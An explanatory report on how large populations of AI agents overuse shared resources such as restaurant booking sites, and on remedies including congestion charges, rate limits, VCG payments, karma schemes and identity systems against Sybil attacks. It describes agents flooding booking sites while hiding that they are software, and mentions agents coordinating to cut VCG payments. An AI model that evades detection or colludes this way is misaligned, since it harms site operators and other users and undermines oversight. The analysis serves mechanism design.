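# Rules, prices and identity systems for large populations of AI agents

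## Why agents that serve their own users well can damage what they share

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending requests, buying or posting, on behalf of its user, who may be a person or an organisation. Such agents became ordinary consumer products in 2026. Muse, an assistant from Meta that books tables and shops online, drew about 2.8 million installs in its first 12 days, according to figures from the research firm Apptopia in Globes' *בלי להוציא דולר על שיווק*. Agents use resources that they share with people and other agents, such as a website's servers, a waiting list or the patience of the people who read complaints. A shared resource is anything many agents draw on whose quality falls as use rises. An agent can do exactly what its user asked and still leave the resource worse for everyone, including that user. Researchers, companies and lawmakers have proposed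 charges, identity checks, technical standards and market rules to prevent this damage.

Restaurant booking was an early example of this problem. In late summer 2026, a venture investor asked his agent, a product named Instinct, to get him a table at 4 Charles Prime Rib, a Manhattan steakhouse that takes bookings through the app Resy. The agent sent Resy about 200 requests an hour and checked every 0.4 seconds when new reservations opened, according to ynet's *מתווכחים על ארוחה שאף אחד מהם לא טעם*. Resy blocked the investor's account, which he discovered only when he tried to book a dinner with his parents. Resy later restored the account and said it does not allow outside bots.

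In The Indian Express' *Put your AI agents to work with these 5 killer tasks*, a columnist set two agents to wait for a table at a 12-seat restaurant in Oakland where the slots had always gone before he could click. Both failed repeatedly before one reached the confirmation screen for a date in late November, which delighted him. The agent was working properly, because a freed table goes to whoever asks next, and asking very often is the right way to get one.

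Suppose a thousand people give their agents the same errand. At the Instinct agent's ordinary pace, they send 200,000 requests an hour, or about 56 a second. At its opening-time pace, they send 2,500 a second. The restaurant has no more tables than before. Resy has to pay for extra capacity, let the site slow down, or block accounts, and anyone booking by hand has almost no chance of getting a table.

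Press reports suggest that something like this has begun, though they are anecdotes. In *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts*, Barmann (2026) describes trying to book a table at a San Francisco steakhouse the minute reservations were released. Each attempt returned an error, and a month of reservations was gone in about 90 seconds. He suspects bots but cannot show it. The Insider's *Британские рестораны возвращаются к бронированию по телефону из-за ИИ-агентов* cites sources at Resy who said they have to block many accounts over that steakhouse. It also reports that British restaurateurs are going back to taking bookings by telephone. One of them, Dave Strauss of Bouchon Racine in London, has already answered a call from an AI agent.

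There are firmer figures for an older kind of bot, which books restaurant tables for resale. When these bots arrived in 2023, no-shows at one New York restaurant group rose from between 5% and 10% of bookings to 25%, its operations director said in FOX Business' *Restaurateur says 'fighting for our lives' against reservation scalping trend*. Restaurant profit margins are 5% to 10% in good times. Resale bots book tables that may go unused. An agent booking for its own user has less reason to do that, so the 25% figure probably overstates what personal agents cost a restaurant. Still, Barmann quotes a New York restaurateur who considers AI bookings the most likely to be cancelled and the most prone to errors, such as a table for five when two people turn up.

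### What effort used to do

People crowded booking sites long before agents existed, and the sites mostly kept working, partly because making a request took effort. Refreshing a page, filling in an application or writing an angry letter takes a person minutes, and that time limits the number of requests as a fee would, although nobody collects any money. It also screens out weaker requests, since a customer who spends an evening on a complaint usually has a real grievance.

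Agents and chatbots remove most of that effort. An executive at a large restaurant group estimates that chatbots now write about half the complaint letters she receives, according to ynet. That is a guess, but one customer did forget to delete the chatbot's reply from the top of her e-mail. A typical letter has seven polished paragraphs about a wait for a table, with a demand for an explanation and compensation. The manager still has to read it, but can no longer judge from its length and polish whether the complaint is serious. Some restaurants now use AI to reply, and credit card companies also use automated systems when a dispute reaches them. The same may happen with job applications. The columnist with the Oakland booking also had his agents apply for jobs for his former nanny.

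A flat subscription fee limits how many people have an agent but does little to limit how often each agent makes requests. OpenAI's dots, for example, comes with a $100-a-month subscription.

Agents also choose more alike than people do, since a thousand agents may run on just two or three models. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) states that agents that receive the same input respond with the same probabilities. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for Australia's AI Safety Institute, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe how this could affect a market such as energy retail. If one seller cut its price slightly, a large population of shopping agents would switch to it together. The seller, unable to handle the demand, would raise its price, and the whole population would move to the next-cheapest seller,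 which would then do the same. Human customers would have switched gradually over weeks, and many would never have noticed the offer.

Websites also have trouble telling agents from people. According to Fingerprint's *How to Detect Instinct's AI Agent*, Instinct logs in with its user's password, asks the user by text message for any security code, and does not identify itself as software. Fingerprint sells bot detection, so it has an interest in making the difficulty sound serious, but the investor's case fits its description. A rule that treats agents differently from people is hard to apply to traffic like this.

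### The commons problem in four boxes

An externality is a cost that one party imposes on others without paying for it. A small example with invented numbers shows how externalities trap agents that do their jobs well.

Two agents, A and B, are trying to get the same table for their users, and it is worth 10 to either user. Each agent can check the site once an hour or constantly. If both check at the same rate, each has an even chance, worth 5. If only one checks constantly, it gets the table nine times in ten, so its chance is worth 9 and the other's is worth 1. Each agent that checks constantly also slows the site, which lowers both users' results by 1. Each box lists the result for A's user first.

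| | B checks hourly | B checks constantly |
|---|---|---|
| **A checks hourly** | 5, 5 | 0, 8 |
| **A checks constantly** | 8, 0 | 3, 3 |

A's user does better if A checks constantly, whatever B does. The user gets 8 instead of 5 if B checks hourly, and 3 instead of 0 if B checks constantly. The same holds for B and its user. So both agents check constantly and each user gets 3, although each would get 5 if both agents checked hourly. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no participant gains by changing only its own choice. An agent that went back to hourly checks alone would reduce its user's payoff from 3 to 0.

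The same arithmetic applies to larger groups. Suppose constant checking improves a user's prospects by *g*, all of it taken from other users because the number of tables is fixed, and also slows the service, leaving each of *n* users worse off by *c*. (In the table *g* is 4, *c* is 1 and *n* is 2.) An agent serving only its user checks constantly whenever *g* is greater than *c*, and each agent that does so makes the group worse off by *n* times *c*. Once every agent checks constantly, the gains cancel out and each user is worse off by *n* times *c*. On a big site one more agent barely slows the service, so *c* is tiny and *g* is almost always greater, but the combined slowdown from thousands of agents can be large.

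Agents that each serve their own user can together damage what they share, as in the tragedy of the commons, where herders who each add one more cow ruin the pasture. Reid and colleagues give a digital version in which several agents share a daily allowance of calls to a paid online service. Each agent uses the service freely because its own task benefits, so the allowance runs out early and even the agents that used little stall.

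Mechanism design is the study of how to choose rules so that self-interested participants produce a wanted outcome. The designer changes the participants' payoffs but not their aims. Suppose Resy charged 4 for constant checking. If the other agent checks hourly, the payoff from constant checking falls from 8 to 4, which is less than the 5 from checking hourly. If the other agent checks constantly, it falls from 3 to −1, which is less than 0. Both agents now do best by checking hourly. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) divides a mechanism into a decision rule, which restricts what can happen, and a transfer rule, which assigns payments and penalties. The charge is a transfer rule. A rate limit, which caps how many actions one account may take in a given time, is a decision rule because it removes the option of constant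 checking.

Both depend on knowing who is behind each account. If A's user can open sixty accounts, a limit of one check an hour per account still allows that user a check every minute. Creating extra identities so that one party can pose as many is called a Sybil attack. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone undermining an online vote with fake identities, and points out that anonymity makes the attack possible.

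### Train the agents or change the rules?

Much AI safety work tries to make an agent do what its user actually wants, which is valuable but does not help here. In the table above, the faithful agent takes 8 over 5. A careless agent that went a few hours without checking would do less harm to the site. Greater skill does not reliably help either. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) reports that more sophisticated agents can overload a scarce resource more, depending on the capacity available per agent.

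An exception is when an agent overuses a resource so badly that its own user suffers later. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), for example, agents told to keep their own electricity running could drain a reserve that all of them needed. A more far-sighted agent would serve its user better in that setting, but how much better depends on what share of the benefit from its restraint goes to that user. Among thousands of agents, that share is close to zero.

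Perhaps developers should train agents to hold back for the sake of others, even when this serves the user less well. This idea is more promising for agents than for people, who can't all be retrained. A few companies make the models behind most agents, so one change by one company could reach millions of users at once. Part of the problem is also that an agent may overlook the health of a shared resource entirely unless someone specifies it as a goal, as Reid and colleagues note. They include such instructions among their recommended controls.

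However, they do not think voluntary restraint is enough. An organisation whose agents respect the shared resource is, in their words, "quickly out-extracted by counterparties that do not". In the table, the restrained agent's user gets 0 and the other gets 8. Users will notice the difference in results. The columnist's readers learned which of two competing products got the table, but not how many requests each had sent. According to Globes, Meta's AI chief has publicly mocked Instinct and boasted that Meta's product is faster. In this market, a company whose agent was slower because it showed restraint would give customers a reason to leave.

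This reply is an inference from competitive pressure, and Reid and colleagues do not measure how fast restrained agents lose ground. It is weaker if one company runs nearly all the agents on a site, because that company would bear most of the damage itself and might well slow them down. It is also weaker if all the large developers agree on restraint, because no user could then gain by switching among them. But each developer would profit from quietly breaking that agreement, so the restraint would depend on a rule that somebody monitors and enforces by punishing breaches.

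Training has a second difficulty, which would remain even if every developer were sincere. An agent that wants to leave room for others has to know how much room to leave, and copies of one model tend to reach the same answer. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), groups of 50 agents received a one-sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip. They crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty, so the warning shifted the crowding to a different road without reducing it.

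The alternative to changing the agents is to build infrastructure around them. Chan and colleagues compare the two approaches to road safety, where driver training changes the drivers, while traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras change the road. They consider the approaches complementary, which seems right. Restraint in the agent is worth having wherever it hardly disadvantages the user, such as checking for a table every minute when checking every second brings no advantage. Where restraint means losing the table, it probably will not last without a rule that binds the other agents too.

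### Four families of fix, and the evidence for them

- **Charges and limits** put a price or a cap on each use, so that the thousandth request costs its sender something or does not go through.
- **Identity systems** link an agent to a real person or organisation, or at least prove that one person is not posing as fifty.
- **Protocols** are shared technical formats through which agents declare what they are, make agreements and pay.
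- **Market rules** govern places where agents trade, for instance by setting how an auction works or by halting trade automatically when prices move too fast.

Evidence about these fixes comes in several kinds, each suited to different questions. Formal theory can prove that a charge of 4 ends constant checking in the example above if agents respond to charges as the theory assumes, but it cannot establish that agents on real models respond that way. Researchers can test that in laboratory experiments by changing one rule and holding everything else fixed, though usually with a few dozen agents, an artificial task and models that newer ones soon replace. Published designs and specifications describe what a system would allow and what it would need from others, but not whether it will be adopted. Adoption matters a lot here because, as Chan and colleagues observe, an identifier for agents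 is useful only if other parties recognise it.

Measurements of live systems cover real users with real money at stake, but several things tend to change at once, so it is hard to attribute the result to any one rule. Case reports, such as those of the Resy ban, show that something can happen but provide very little evidence of how often it does.

The record of older automated systems covers years of use and includes opponents who adapted to each new rule, but the earlier bots had different owners and different aims from today's AI agents. New York's law against selling restaurant reservations without the restaurant's consent, in force since February 2025, was aimed at resellers. By October 2026, Jackson (2026) was asking in *Wait, Are Any of These AI Restaurant Reservation Apps Even Legal?* how the law applied to agents that book a table for their own users.

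## What economic theory says about charges, quotas and rate limits

In the booking example, a charge of 4 stopped both agents from checking constantly, and any charge above 3 would have done the same. A real service needs a more exact figure, because too low a charge lets the crowding continue and too high a charge turns away requests that were worth making. Economists have worked on this problem for a century, mostly for roads. Their usual answer is a congestion charge, a price per use that rises with load.

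The English economist A. C. Pigou described the standard example of congestion in 1920. Two roads join the same places, and drivers spread out until both roads are equally troublesome. Moving a few carts off the crowded road would greatly help the drivers who stay on it and barely slow the other road, so Pigou proposed a tax on the crowded one. McDonald (2013), in *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls*, shows that Pigou was trying to prove that industries with rising costs produce too much even without externalities, although economists often credit him with inventing the congestion charge in this example. The American economist Frank Knight refuted Pigou's argument in 1924, and Pigou dropped the example from later editions of his book. Transport economists revived it in the 1950s.

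The right charge for a request is the cost of the delay it adds for other senders. Suppose *x* requests are in the system and the delay to each costs its sender *d*(*x*). One more request raises that cost by *d*′(*x*) for each of the *x* requests already there, so the charge should be *x*·*d*′(*x*). Senders already bear the cost of their own delay, so if they must also pay this charge, they will send a request only if it is worth more than its total cost to everyone.

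William Vickrey, the economist who did most to turn this into practical proposals, applied the same rule to queues. In *Principles and Applications of Congestion Pricing* (1993), he explains that a car's charge should depend on how long the queue lasts after that car gets through, because the car delays those behind it until the queue clears. A car at the start of the rush should therefore pay the most, although it hardly waits. The same is true of an agent that sends its request the instant a restaurant releases its tables.

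AI services also face this problem. Providers usually bill by the token, a small unit of text, and He, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Token Economics for LLM Agents* that a flat price per token does not account for the externality. Two requests of equal length can delay other users by very different amounts, depending on when they arrive. A discount for jobs that can wait comes closer to a congestion charge. *Congestion-Aware Adaptive Routing for LLM Classification* (2026) derives such a charge for sending jobs to different language models, and shows that once the prices are fixed, the cheapest route for each type of job can be chosen without considering the other types.

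### A worked example

Suppose 100 users each have one request for the same server. The values of the requests are spread evenly from 0 to 100 cents. When users send *x* requests, delay costs each sender *x* cents.

With free access, users keep sending requests until the last one gains them nothing. That happens at 50 requests, when delay costs 50 cents per request and the least valuable request sent is worth 50 cents. The requests are worth 75 cents on average, or 3,750 cents in total. Subtracting the 2,500 cents lost to delay leaves a net benefit of 1,250 cents.

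Fewer requests would be better. If users send only the *x* most valuable requests, those requests are worth 100*x* − *x*²/2 cents in total, and delay subtracts *x*² cents. The net benefit peaks at 1,667 cents, with about 33 requests. At that level, an extra request adds 1 cent of delay for each of about 33 senders, so the right charge is 33 cents. Each sender then bears about 67 cents in delay and charge combined, so only the 33 users whose requests are worth more than that send them.

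However, the charge raises 1,111 cents, so users keep only 556 cents unless they get the money back. That is less than half of what they had under free access, so users may oppose a charge even if they fully understand it.

A cap needs no payments. Suppose the server admits 33 requests, chosen by lottery from everyone who wants to send one. The delay costs 33 cents, so 67 users enter, and the winners' requests are worth 67 cents on average. The net benefit is 1,111 cents, which is less than with no rule. The lottery is as likely to reject a request worth 90 cents as one worth 40, and the shorter delay attracts 17 users who would stay away without the cap. No lottery beats free access here, because the net benefit with *k* places is *k*(100 − *k*)/2, which rises until *k* reaches 50, where the cap has no effect.

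If delay rises more steeply, costing each sender *x*²/50 cents, free access still leads to 50 requests, a delay cost of 50 cents per sender and a net benefit of 1,250 cents. But a lottery for 41 places now produces a higher net benefit.

| | Delay cost *x* | Delay cost *x*²/50 |
|---|---|---|
| **Free access** | 50 requests, net benefit 1,250 | 50 requests, net benefit 1,250 |
| **Lottery** | 33 places, net benefit 1,111 | 41 places, net benefit 1,361 |
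| **Right charge** | 33 cents, net benefit 1,667 | 44 cents, net benefit 2,037 |

With the steeper delay, turning away nine requests cuts the delay cost from 50 cents to about 33. In the linear case, the same cut requires turning away 17. So a limit that ignores value helps when a service is close to capacity and a few more requests would slow everyone down badly, but it may do more harm than good further from capacity. Even in the steep case, the lottery adds only 111 cents, compared with 787 for the right charge.

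Most rate limits are less crude than this lottery because they cap each account's requests, so an agent allowed ten requests a day can drop its user's least important ones. But every user still gets the same ten requests, whether they have one minor errand or forty urgent ones.

The owner of the server may not want the right charge either. In the linear case, an owner seeking the most revenue would charge 50 cents and sell 25 requests. The net benefit would be 1,563 cents, more than under free access, but users would keep only 313 of it. Knight showed, as McDonald recounts, that a private owner of Pigou's crowded road would set the efficient toll, because drivers can always take the other road and so will pay only for the advantage of using this one. A booking site with exclusive rights to a restaurant's tables faces no such alternative. *Should Congestion Tolls Be Set by the Government*,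 a discussion paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, disagrees with Knight, concluding that private tolls would harm motorists and lengthen their journeys.

### Prices or quantities when demand is uncertain

If the server's owner knows what requests are worth, a charge of 33 cents and a cap of 33 requests sold to the highest bidders give the same result. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) works out which is better when the regulator has to set either the charge or the cap before knowing the costs.

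Suppose the owner fixes the rule in the morning, and in the afternoon every request turns out to be worth 30 cents more. In the linear case, the best number of requests is now 43. The fixed charge lets in 48 and the fixed cap lets in 33, so the charge comes closer, with a net benefit of 2,779 cents compared with 2,667 for the cap. In the steep case, the cap is slightly better, with a net benefit of 3,037 cents compared with 3,014 for the charge, because the extra requests that the charge lets in do more damage.

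Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a price over a quantity is σ²(*C*″ + *B*″)/2*C*″². For requests, *C*″ is the slope of the users' marginal cost of holding back, *B*″ is the slope of the marginal benefit to everyone else, and σ² measures the uncertainty about the users' costs. *B*″ is negative because each further cut in traffic helps less than the one before. The price is better if the cost slope is steeper than the benefit slope, as in the linear case, where the slopes are 2 and 1. The quantity is better if the benefit slope is steeper, as in the steep case, where they are about 2.3 and 2.7. Weitzman's extreme example is a rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. It is better to order that number directly, because a price per flight might bring the wrong number. Similarly, a cap is safer for a server that crashes above a certain load.

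The same test may work where many services each set their own rules. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) finds that it still applies when several jurisdictions regulate pollution that crosses their borders, provided that their uncertainties are independent. A service could also hand out quotas and let users sell them, but *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* finds that fixed quotas can be more efficient than tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes. This is a reason to be cautious about, for example, a single permit that agents could use for either restaurant bookings or complaints.

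All this matters less if the regulator can keep changing the rule. Vickrey expected road authorities to find their tolls by trial and error, starting from the average delay multiplied by the estimated value of time, then raising the toll at hours with a queue and lowering it at hours with spare capacity. A website could do this every minute, and some blockchains already adjust their fees automatically. Vickrey also insisted that tolls should change smoothly, because drivers race to beat a sudden increase or hold back for a decrease. Agents that can watch a price continuously would probably race even harder to beat an increase. Vickrey thought that a single peak-hour rate could lose at least half of the possible gain.

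### The price of anarchy

Theorists use congestion games to study how much harm free access can do in general. In a congestion game, each agent chooses among shared resources, and the cost of using a resource depends on how many agents chose it. The price of anarchy for a class of games is the highest ratio, across all games in the class, of the total cost in the worst Nash equilibrium to the lowest possible total cost. A value of 1 means that selfish choices do not raise the total cost above this minimum.

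In a modern version of Pigou's example, one road always takes an hour and the other takes *x* hours when a share *x* of the drivers use it. The second road never takes longer than the first, so everyone takes it and spends an hour. If half the drivers took each road, the average would be 45 minutes. Individual choice therefore makes the average trip 4/3 as long as it could be. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that this ratio is never higher in any road network where delays rise linearly and each driver is a negligible part of the traffic. When each agent is large enough to affect the delay by itself, the bound for linear delays is 5/2.

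These bounds are less reassuring than they sound. If the second road's time rose with the tenth power of *x*, total travel time under free choice would be about 3.5 times the minimum, and a server near capacity can behave more like that road than like the linear one. Comparing costs can also hide a large loss of benefit. In the linear worked example, delay plus the value of unsent requests comes to 3,750 cents under free access and 3,333 at best, a ratio of only 1.125, but free access loses a quarter of the possible net benefit.

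However, the worst equilibria may be rare. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, prove that in a game that reaches the worst-case ratio, every agent is indifferent between its equilibrium choice and its choice in the best allocation. For example, any of Pigou's drivers could move to the fixed road and still arrive in an hour. Hill and colleagues conclude that such games arise only under finely tuned conditions, and that agents could avoid the bad outcome by choosing at random among options that are equally good for them. A developer could program agents to do this without making users worse off.

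This result is encouraging for routing problems but does not cover the booking contest, because the proof assumes that a resource never becomes better as more agents choose it. In the booking example, hourly checking gives an agent a better result when both agents do it, and each agent strictly prefers to check constantly. Hill and colleagues also note that even the best tolls can leave some inefficiency when the number of agents is limited.

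### Asking agents what a request is worth

The right charge depends on the users' values, which the service usually does not know. *Congestion Pricing* (Heller, Johnen and Schmitz, 2018) shows that, without this knowledge, a single price is generally not optimal for a limited number of drivers. If many of them are in a hurry, too many pay and the road is too slow, and if few are, the road is underused. The paper proposes a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payment, in which each participant reports a value, the mechanism chooses the best allocation for those reports, and each participant pays an amount equal to the value the others lose because of its presence.

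In an invented example, requests from agents A, B and C are worth 90, 60 and 40 cents. A lone request is not delayed, two requests cost each sender 10 cents in delay, and three cost each sender 30. The best choice is to admit A and B, for a net benefit of 130 cents. Without A, the service would have admitted B and C, who would have gained 80 cents between them. With A present, B gains 50 before payments and C gains nothing, so A pays the difference of 30 cents. By the same reasoning, B also pays 30.

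An agent cannot gain by lying, because its report affects whether the service admits it but not the price it then pays. If C claimed that its request was worth 100 cents, the service would admit A and C and charge C 50 cents. C's user would pay 50 cents and lose 10 to delay for a request worth 40, leaving the user 20 cents worse off.

Heller and colleagues find that the loss from using a single price becomes negligible as the number of drivers grows. A busy website could therefore often manage with an ordinary congestion charge and use the more elaborate mechanism only for a few large users. Software agents could also easily report their values to a central authority, which Heller and colleagues observe was once hard for drivers.

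VCG also has drawbacks, which are worst when agents trade with each other. Suppose a seller's agent would accept 40 for an item and a buyer's agent would pay up to 70. To make both report truthfully, the buyer has to pay the seller's 40 and the seller has to receive the buyer's 70, so somebody else must supply the missing 30. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no design avoids this problem. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, summarizes their result as showing that no mechanism for trade between two parties with private information can be efficient, balance its budget and leave both parties willing to take part. Ghoroghi concludes that the question is which property to relax, and what is lost by relaxing it.

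A marketplace for agents has to give up at least one of them:

- **Efficiency.** Some worthwhile trades fail. If the buyer's value and the seller's cost both run evenly from 0 to 100, the best self-financing voluntary rule allows a trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 25. It still achieves about 84% of the possible gains.
- **A balanced budget.** The platform or a government pays the difference on every trade.
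- **Voluntary participation.** The platform makes some agents trade on terms that leave their users worse off than staying out.

Giving up some efficiency looks like the least bad choice for most consumer markets, since users can leave a platform that forces losses on them, and subsidizing every trade encourages fake trades. The problem is easier for a congested server because its VCG payments bring in money. But if the owner returns that money through refunds that depend on what each user's own agent reported, the agents again have a reason to lie.

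### Do charges favour the rich?

A charge gives places to the users who will pay most, and wealthy users will pay more than poorer ones to meet the same need. Americans have nicknamed tolled express lanes "Lexus lanes" for this reason, and the same objection has stopped some charging schemes. Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025) recount in *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* that New York rejected several plans for a congestion charge before introducing one in January 2025, at a peak toll of $9 instead of the $15 first proposed.

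The strength of the objection depends on measurable facts. Weitzman's *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity* (1977) compares a market price with an equal ration for everyone. It defines a person's need as what that person would buy if all incomes were equal. The price serves need better when needs differ widely and incomes are similar, and the ration does better in the opposite case. In the model, the price is better if the variance of demand among people with the same income is more than half of the variance in the whole population. A booking site could estimate both variances from its own records if it knew its customers' incomes. Weitzman also warned that the comparison leaves out where the revenue goes, which might matter more than anything it includes.

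That warning is an argument for **rebates**. In the linear worked example, returning the 1,111 cents equally gives each of the 100 users 11 cents. Compared with free access, 61 users are then better off and 39 are worse off, none by more than 6 cents. Without the rebate, nobody gains and half the users lose. Rich users can still get the places, but the rebate makes them pay everyone else. As a further guarantee, Vickrey suggested letting drivers wait in a lay-by for as long as the old queue took and then pay only the old toll. A website could similarly keep a slow free queue beside its paid one.

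**Equal budgets** take users' own money out of the bidding. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined people dividing resources at an auction where everyone starts with the same amount to spend. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) adapts this idea for AI agents. Each user would receive the same amount of a virtual currency, and their agent would bid with it for shared resources such as computing power, datasets or high-priority slots. The resulting allocation should pass Dworkin's envy test, meaning that no user would prefer another user's bundle and leftover currency to their own.

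But only the budgets are equal. Tomašev and colleagues admit that more capable agents may bid more cleverly and get more from what they win. People without agents are left out. A wealthy user who cannot buy more currency can still buy a better agent. Letting users freely exchange the currency for money would also defeat much of the scheme's purpose.

**Karma schemes** rely on repeated use. Elokda and colleagues describe a highway with a fast lane, where drivers bid each day with tokens that they cannot sell. The highest bidders get the lane and give up tokens, which the scheme shares among all the drivers. Anyone who yields today therefore has more to bid with later. In a similar scheme for restaurant tables, a diner who let others have the tables on ordinary nights could outbid them on an anniversary.

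If a service simply asks how urgent each request is, every agent will claim the maximum. Aanund Hylland proved in 1980 that, in a single round with at least three possible outcomes and no money, a rule that gives users no reason to lie and never passes over an outcome that everyone would prefer must amount to picking a user at random and doing what that user wants. Karma solves this problem over repeated rounds, because an exaggerated claim today uses up tokens that the user may need tomorrow.

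Elokda and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the equilibrium of a karma scheme maximises the product of all users' long-run benefits. Doubling one user's benefit raises this product as much as doubling another's, so nobody has to judge whose urgency matters more. The proof assumes that users return repeatedly. Someone who wants one hard-to-get restaurant table a year has little use for tokens earned by waiting. Karma therefore seems better suited to everyday shared services, such as computing time within a company, than to rare purchases.

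### Assumptions that agents may break

Much of this theory works best when users make their choices independently. Suppose each of the 100 agents in the linear example has a one-in-three chance of sending its request. If they decide independently, about 33 requests go out each time and the total cost of delay averages 1,133 cents. If they are copies that always decide alike, either all 100 send or none do. The average is still about 33 requests, but the total cost of delay averages 3,333 cents.

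Ezaki and colleagues saw agents crowd together in this way after identical warnings, and *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) treats overload from correlated behaviour as the main safety risk when agents share limited capacity. Correlation also weakens the case for charges. Weitzman found in 1974 that prices gain an advantage over quotas when many producers have independent costs, but lose it when the producers are so alike that they act as one. If a request is worth 60 cents to each of a thousand copies of a model, a price just below that may bring in all of them and a price just above it may bring in none, whereas a cap would at least keep the server running.

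Agents that coordinate could also undermine VCG payments. In the example with three agents, C gets nothing whether it reports 40 or 0. But if it reports 0, A and B each pay 10 cents instead of 30. Three agents from one developer might coordinate this way without being told to.

A charge also works well only if whoever decides to send a request knows what it is worth. Users ask an agent to book a table without saying how much they would pay for the request. People's values also differ widely, and Heller and colleagues cite estimates for American commuters of $7 to $65 for an hour of travel time. An agent that guesses at random will pay for trivial requests and drop important ones, so the charge will work little better than the lottery. Tomašev and colleagues accept that agents would need precise instructions to bid sensibly, and suggest that high bids might require the user's approval. The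 charge must also reach the user or affect the agent's decisions, and it does neither if the developer pays every fee out of a flat subscription.

Finally, many of these schemes assume that each user has one identity. Lotteries, equal rebates, equal budgets and karma all give something to each account, so a Sybil attack defeats them just as it defeats rate limits. A plain charge per request is much harder to cheat this way, because sixty accounts that send one request each together pay the same as one account that sends sixty.

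## Why limits fail when new identities are free, and how identity systems answer

Extra accounts make even a fair lottery easy to cheat. Suppose a booking site holds a draw for restaurant tables and each entry has a 50% chance of winning one. A user with two accounts misses out only if both entries lose, so the chance of getting at least one table is 75%. With five accounts, it is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%.

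Extra accounts give no advantage if everybody opens them. When 100 users with one account each enter a draw for 50 tables, 50 of them get one. When all 100 enter with five accounts each, every entry has a one-in-ten chance, and only about 41 users get a table. The other nine or so tables go to people who have already won one. Users therefore compete by opening accounts, much as they do by constant checking.

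Charging for new accounts could stop it. If an entry wins with probability *p* and a table is worth *v* to a user who has no use for a second one, the first account is worth *pv*. The second helps only when the first loses, so it is worth *p*(1 − *p*)*v*. If the table is worth $10 and each entry has an even chance of winning, the first account is worth $5, the second $2.50 and the third $1.25. Since *p*(1 − *p*) is never more than 1/4, charging a quarter of the table's value is always enough to deter a second account.

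However, the site has to charge everyone the same fee, and users value tables differently. At $2.50, users who value a table at less than $5 stay away, and users who value it at more than $10 still buy a second account. An account that lasts 100 draws would have to cost $250 to have the same effect. Resellers are even harder to deter because they can use every table they win, so each extra account is worth as much to them as the first. A fee high enough to stop them also keeps out every user who values a table at the resale price or less.

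Actual prices are far lower than this. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, note that bots can pay human workers a fraction of a cent to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle many sites use to keep bots out. They also cite an estimate that the underground trade in registering accounts was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million in 2022.

### What the classic results prove

A site that wants to detect duplicate accounts instead of charging for them needs a central authority to vouch for identities, except under conditions that Douceur considered unrealistic. He proved this in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), using a model in which computers know each other only through messages. The model favors the defenders, since every message arrives and nobody can flood the network.

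In this setting, two accounts can show they belong to different participants only by doing something one participant could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time. A participant with 1,000 times the computing power of the weakest honest member can therefore pass as 1,000 members. If the tests do not all happen at once, the participant can take them one after another and create any number of identities.

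Letting members vouch for newcomers does not help much. If a newcomer needs three members to vouch for it, three colluding members can admit any number of fake identities. Even a lone attacker with a weak computer can present a different identity to each group of three honest members if the groups check at different times. With 100 honest members, the attacker can get 33 identities this way.

Douceur's result leaves room for defences that raise the resources an attack requires without preventing it. But those defences work best when participants have similar resources, which is hard to ensure when anyone can rent computing power for their agents. An authority that issues identities would have to make sure that each participant gets only one, and *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers no method for doing so.

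Banning people who misbehave also fails when they can return under a new name. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Friedman and Resnick modeled a large population whose members meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each gains 1. A player who cheats a cooperative partner gains 2 while the partner loses 1, and if both cheat, neither gains anything. When names are permanent, players can keep everyone cooperating by punishing anyone who cheated in the previous round. But if new names are free, a cheat can avoid that punishment by returning as a newcomer.

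One way to deal with this is for established players to cheat newcomers at their first meeting, often enough to make starting over with a new identity unattractive. Newcomers accept this as their dues. If new players replace a share *α* of the population each round, the dues waste *α*/(2 − *α*) of the possible benefit, which is about 5% when a tenth of the players leave and 14% when a quarter do.

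Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does substantially better than one where newcomers are treated poorly until they build a good record. If nobody made mistakes, players could prevent all cheating by threatening to stop cooperating forever after a single act of it, but when mistakes happen, one slip would end all cooperation. The proof assumes that everyone can see the full history of every name, which is more than most websites offer. The result is discouraging for agents that users start for one task and then discard, because each would always be a newcomer unless its user's record came with it.

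Fake accounts can also rate each other in a reputation system, which records past ratings for others to consult before dealing with an agent. *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) is the usual source on what such systems can withstand. The computer scientist Traupman describes a proof that every symmetric system is vulnerable to Sybil attacks. In a symmetric system, scores depend only on the pattern of ratings and not on which account is which.

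An attacker can build a copy of the whole network out of fake accounts and fake ratings. The attacker's copy of the top-rated account has the same pattern of ratings around it as the original, so it gets the same score.

An asymmetric system avoids this by measuring trust from a chosen starting point, such as the accounts that the person asking has already dealt with. A thousand fake accounts that praise each other then get only as much trust as real accounts give them. According to *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021), Cheng and Friedman showed that certain asymmetric systems are Sybil-proof. But an honest newcomer whom nobody has dealt with also gets no trust, which is another form of dues.

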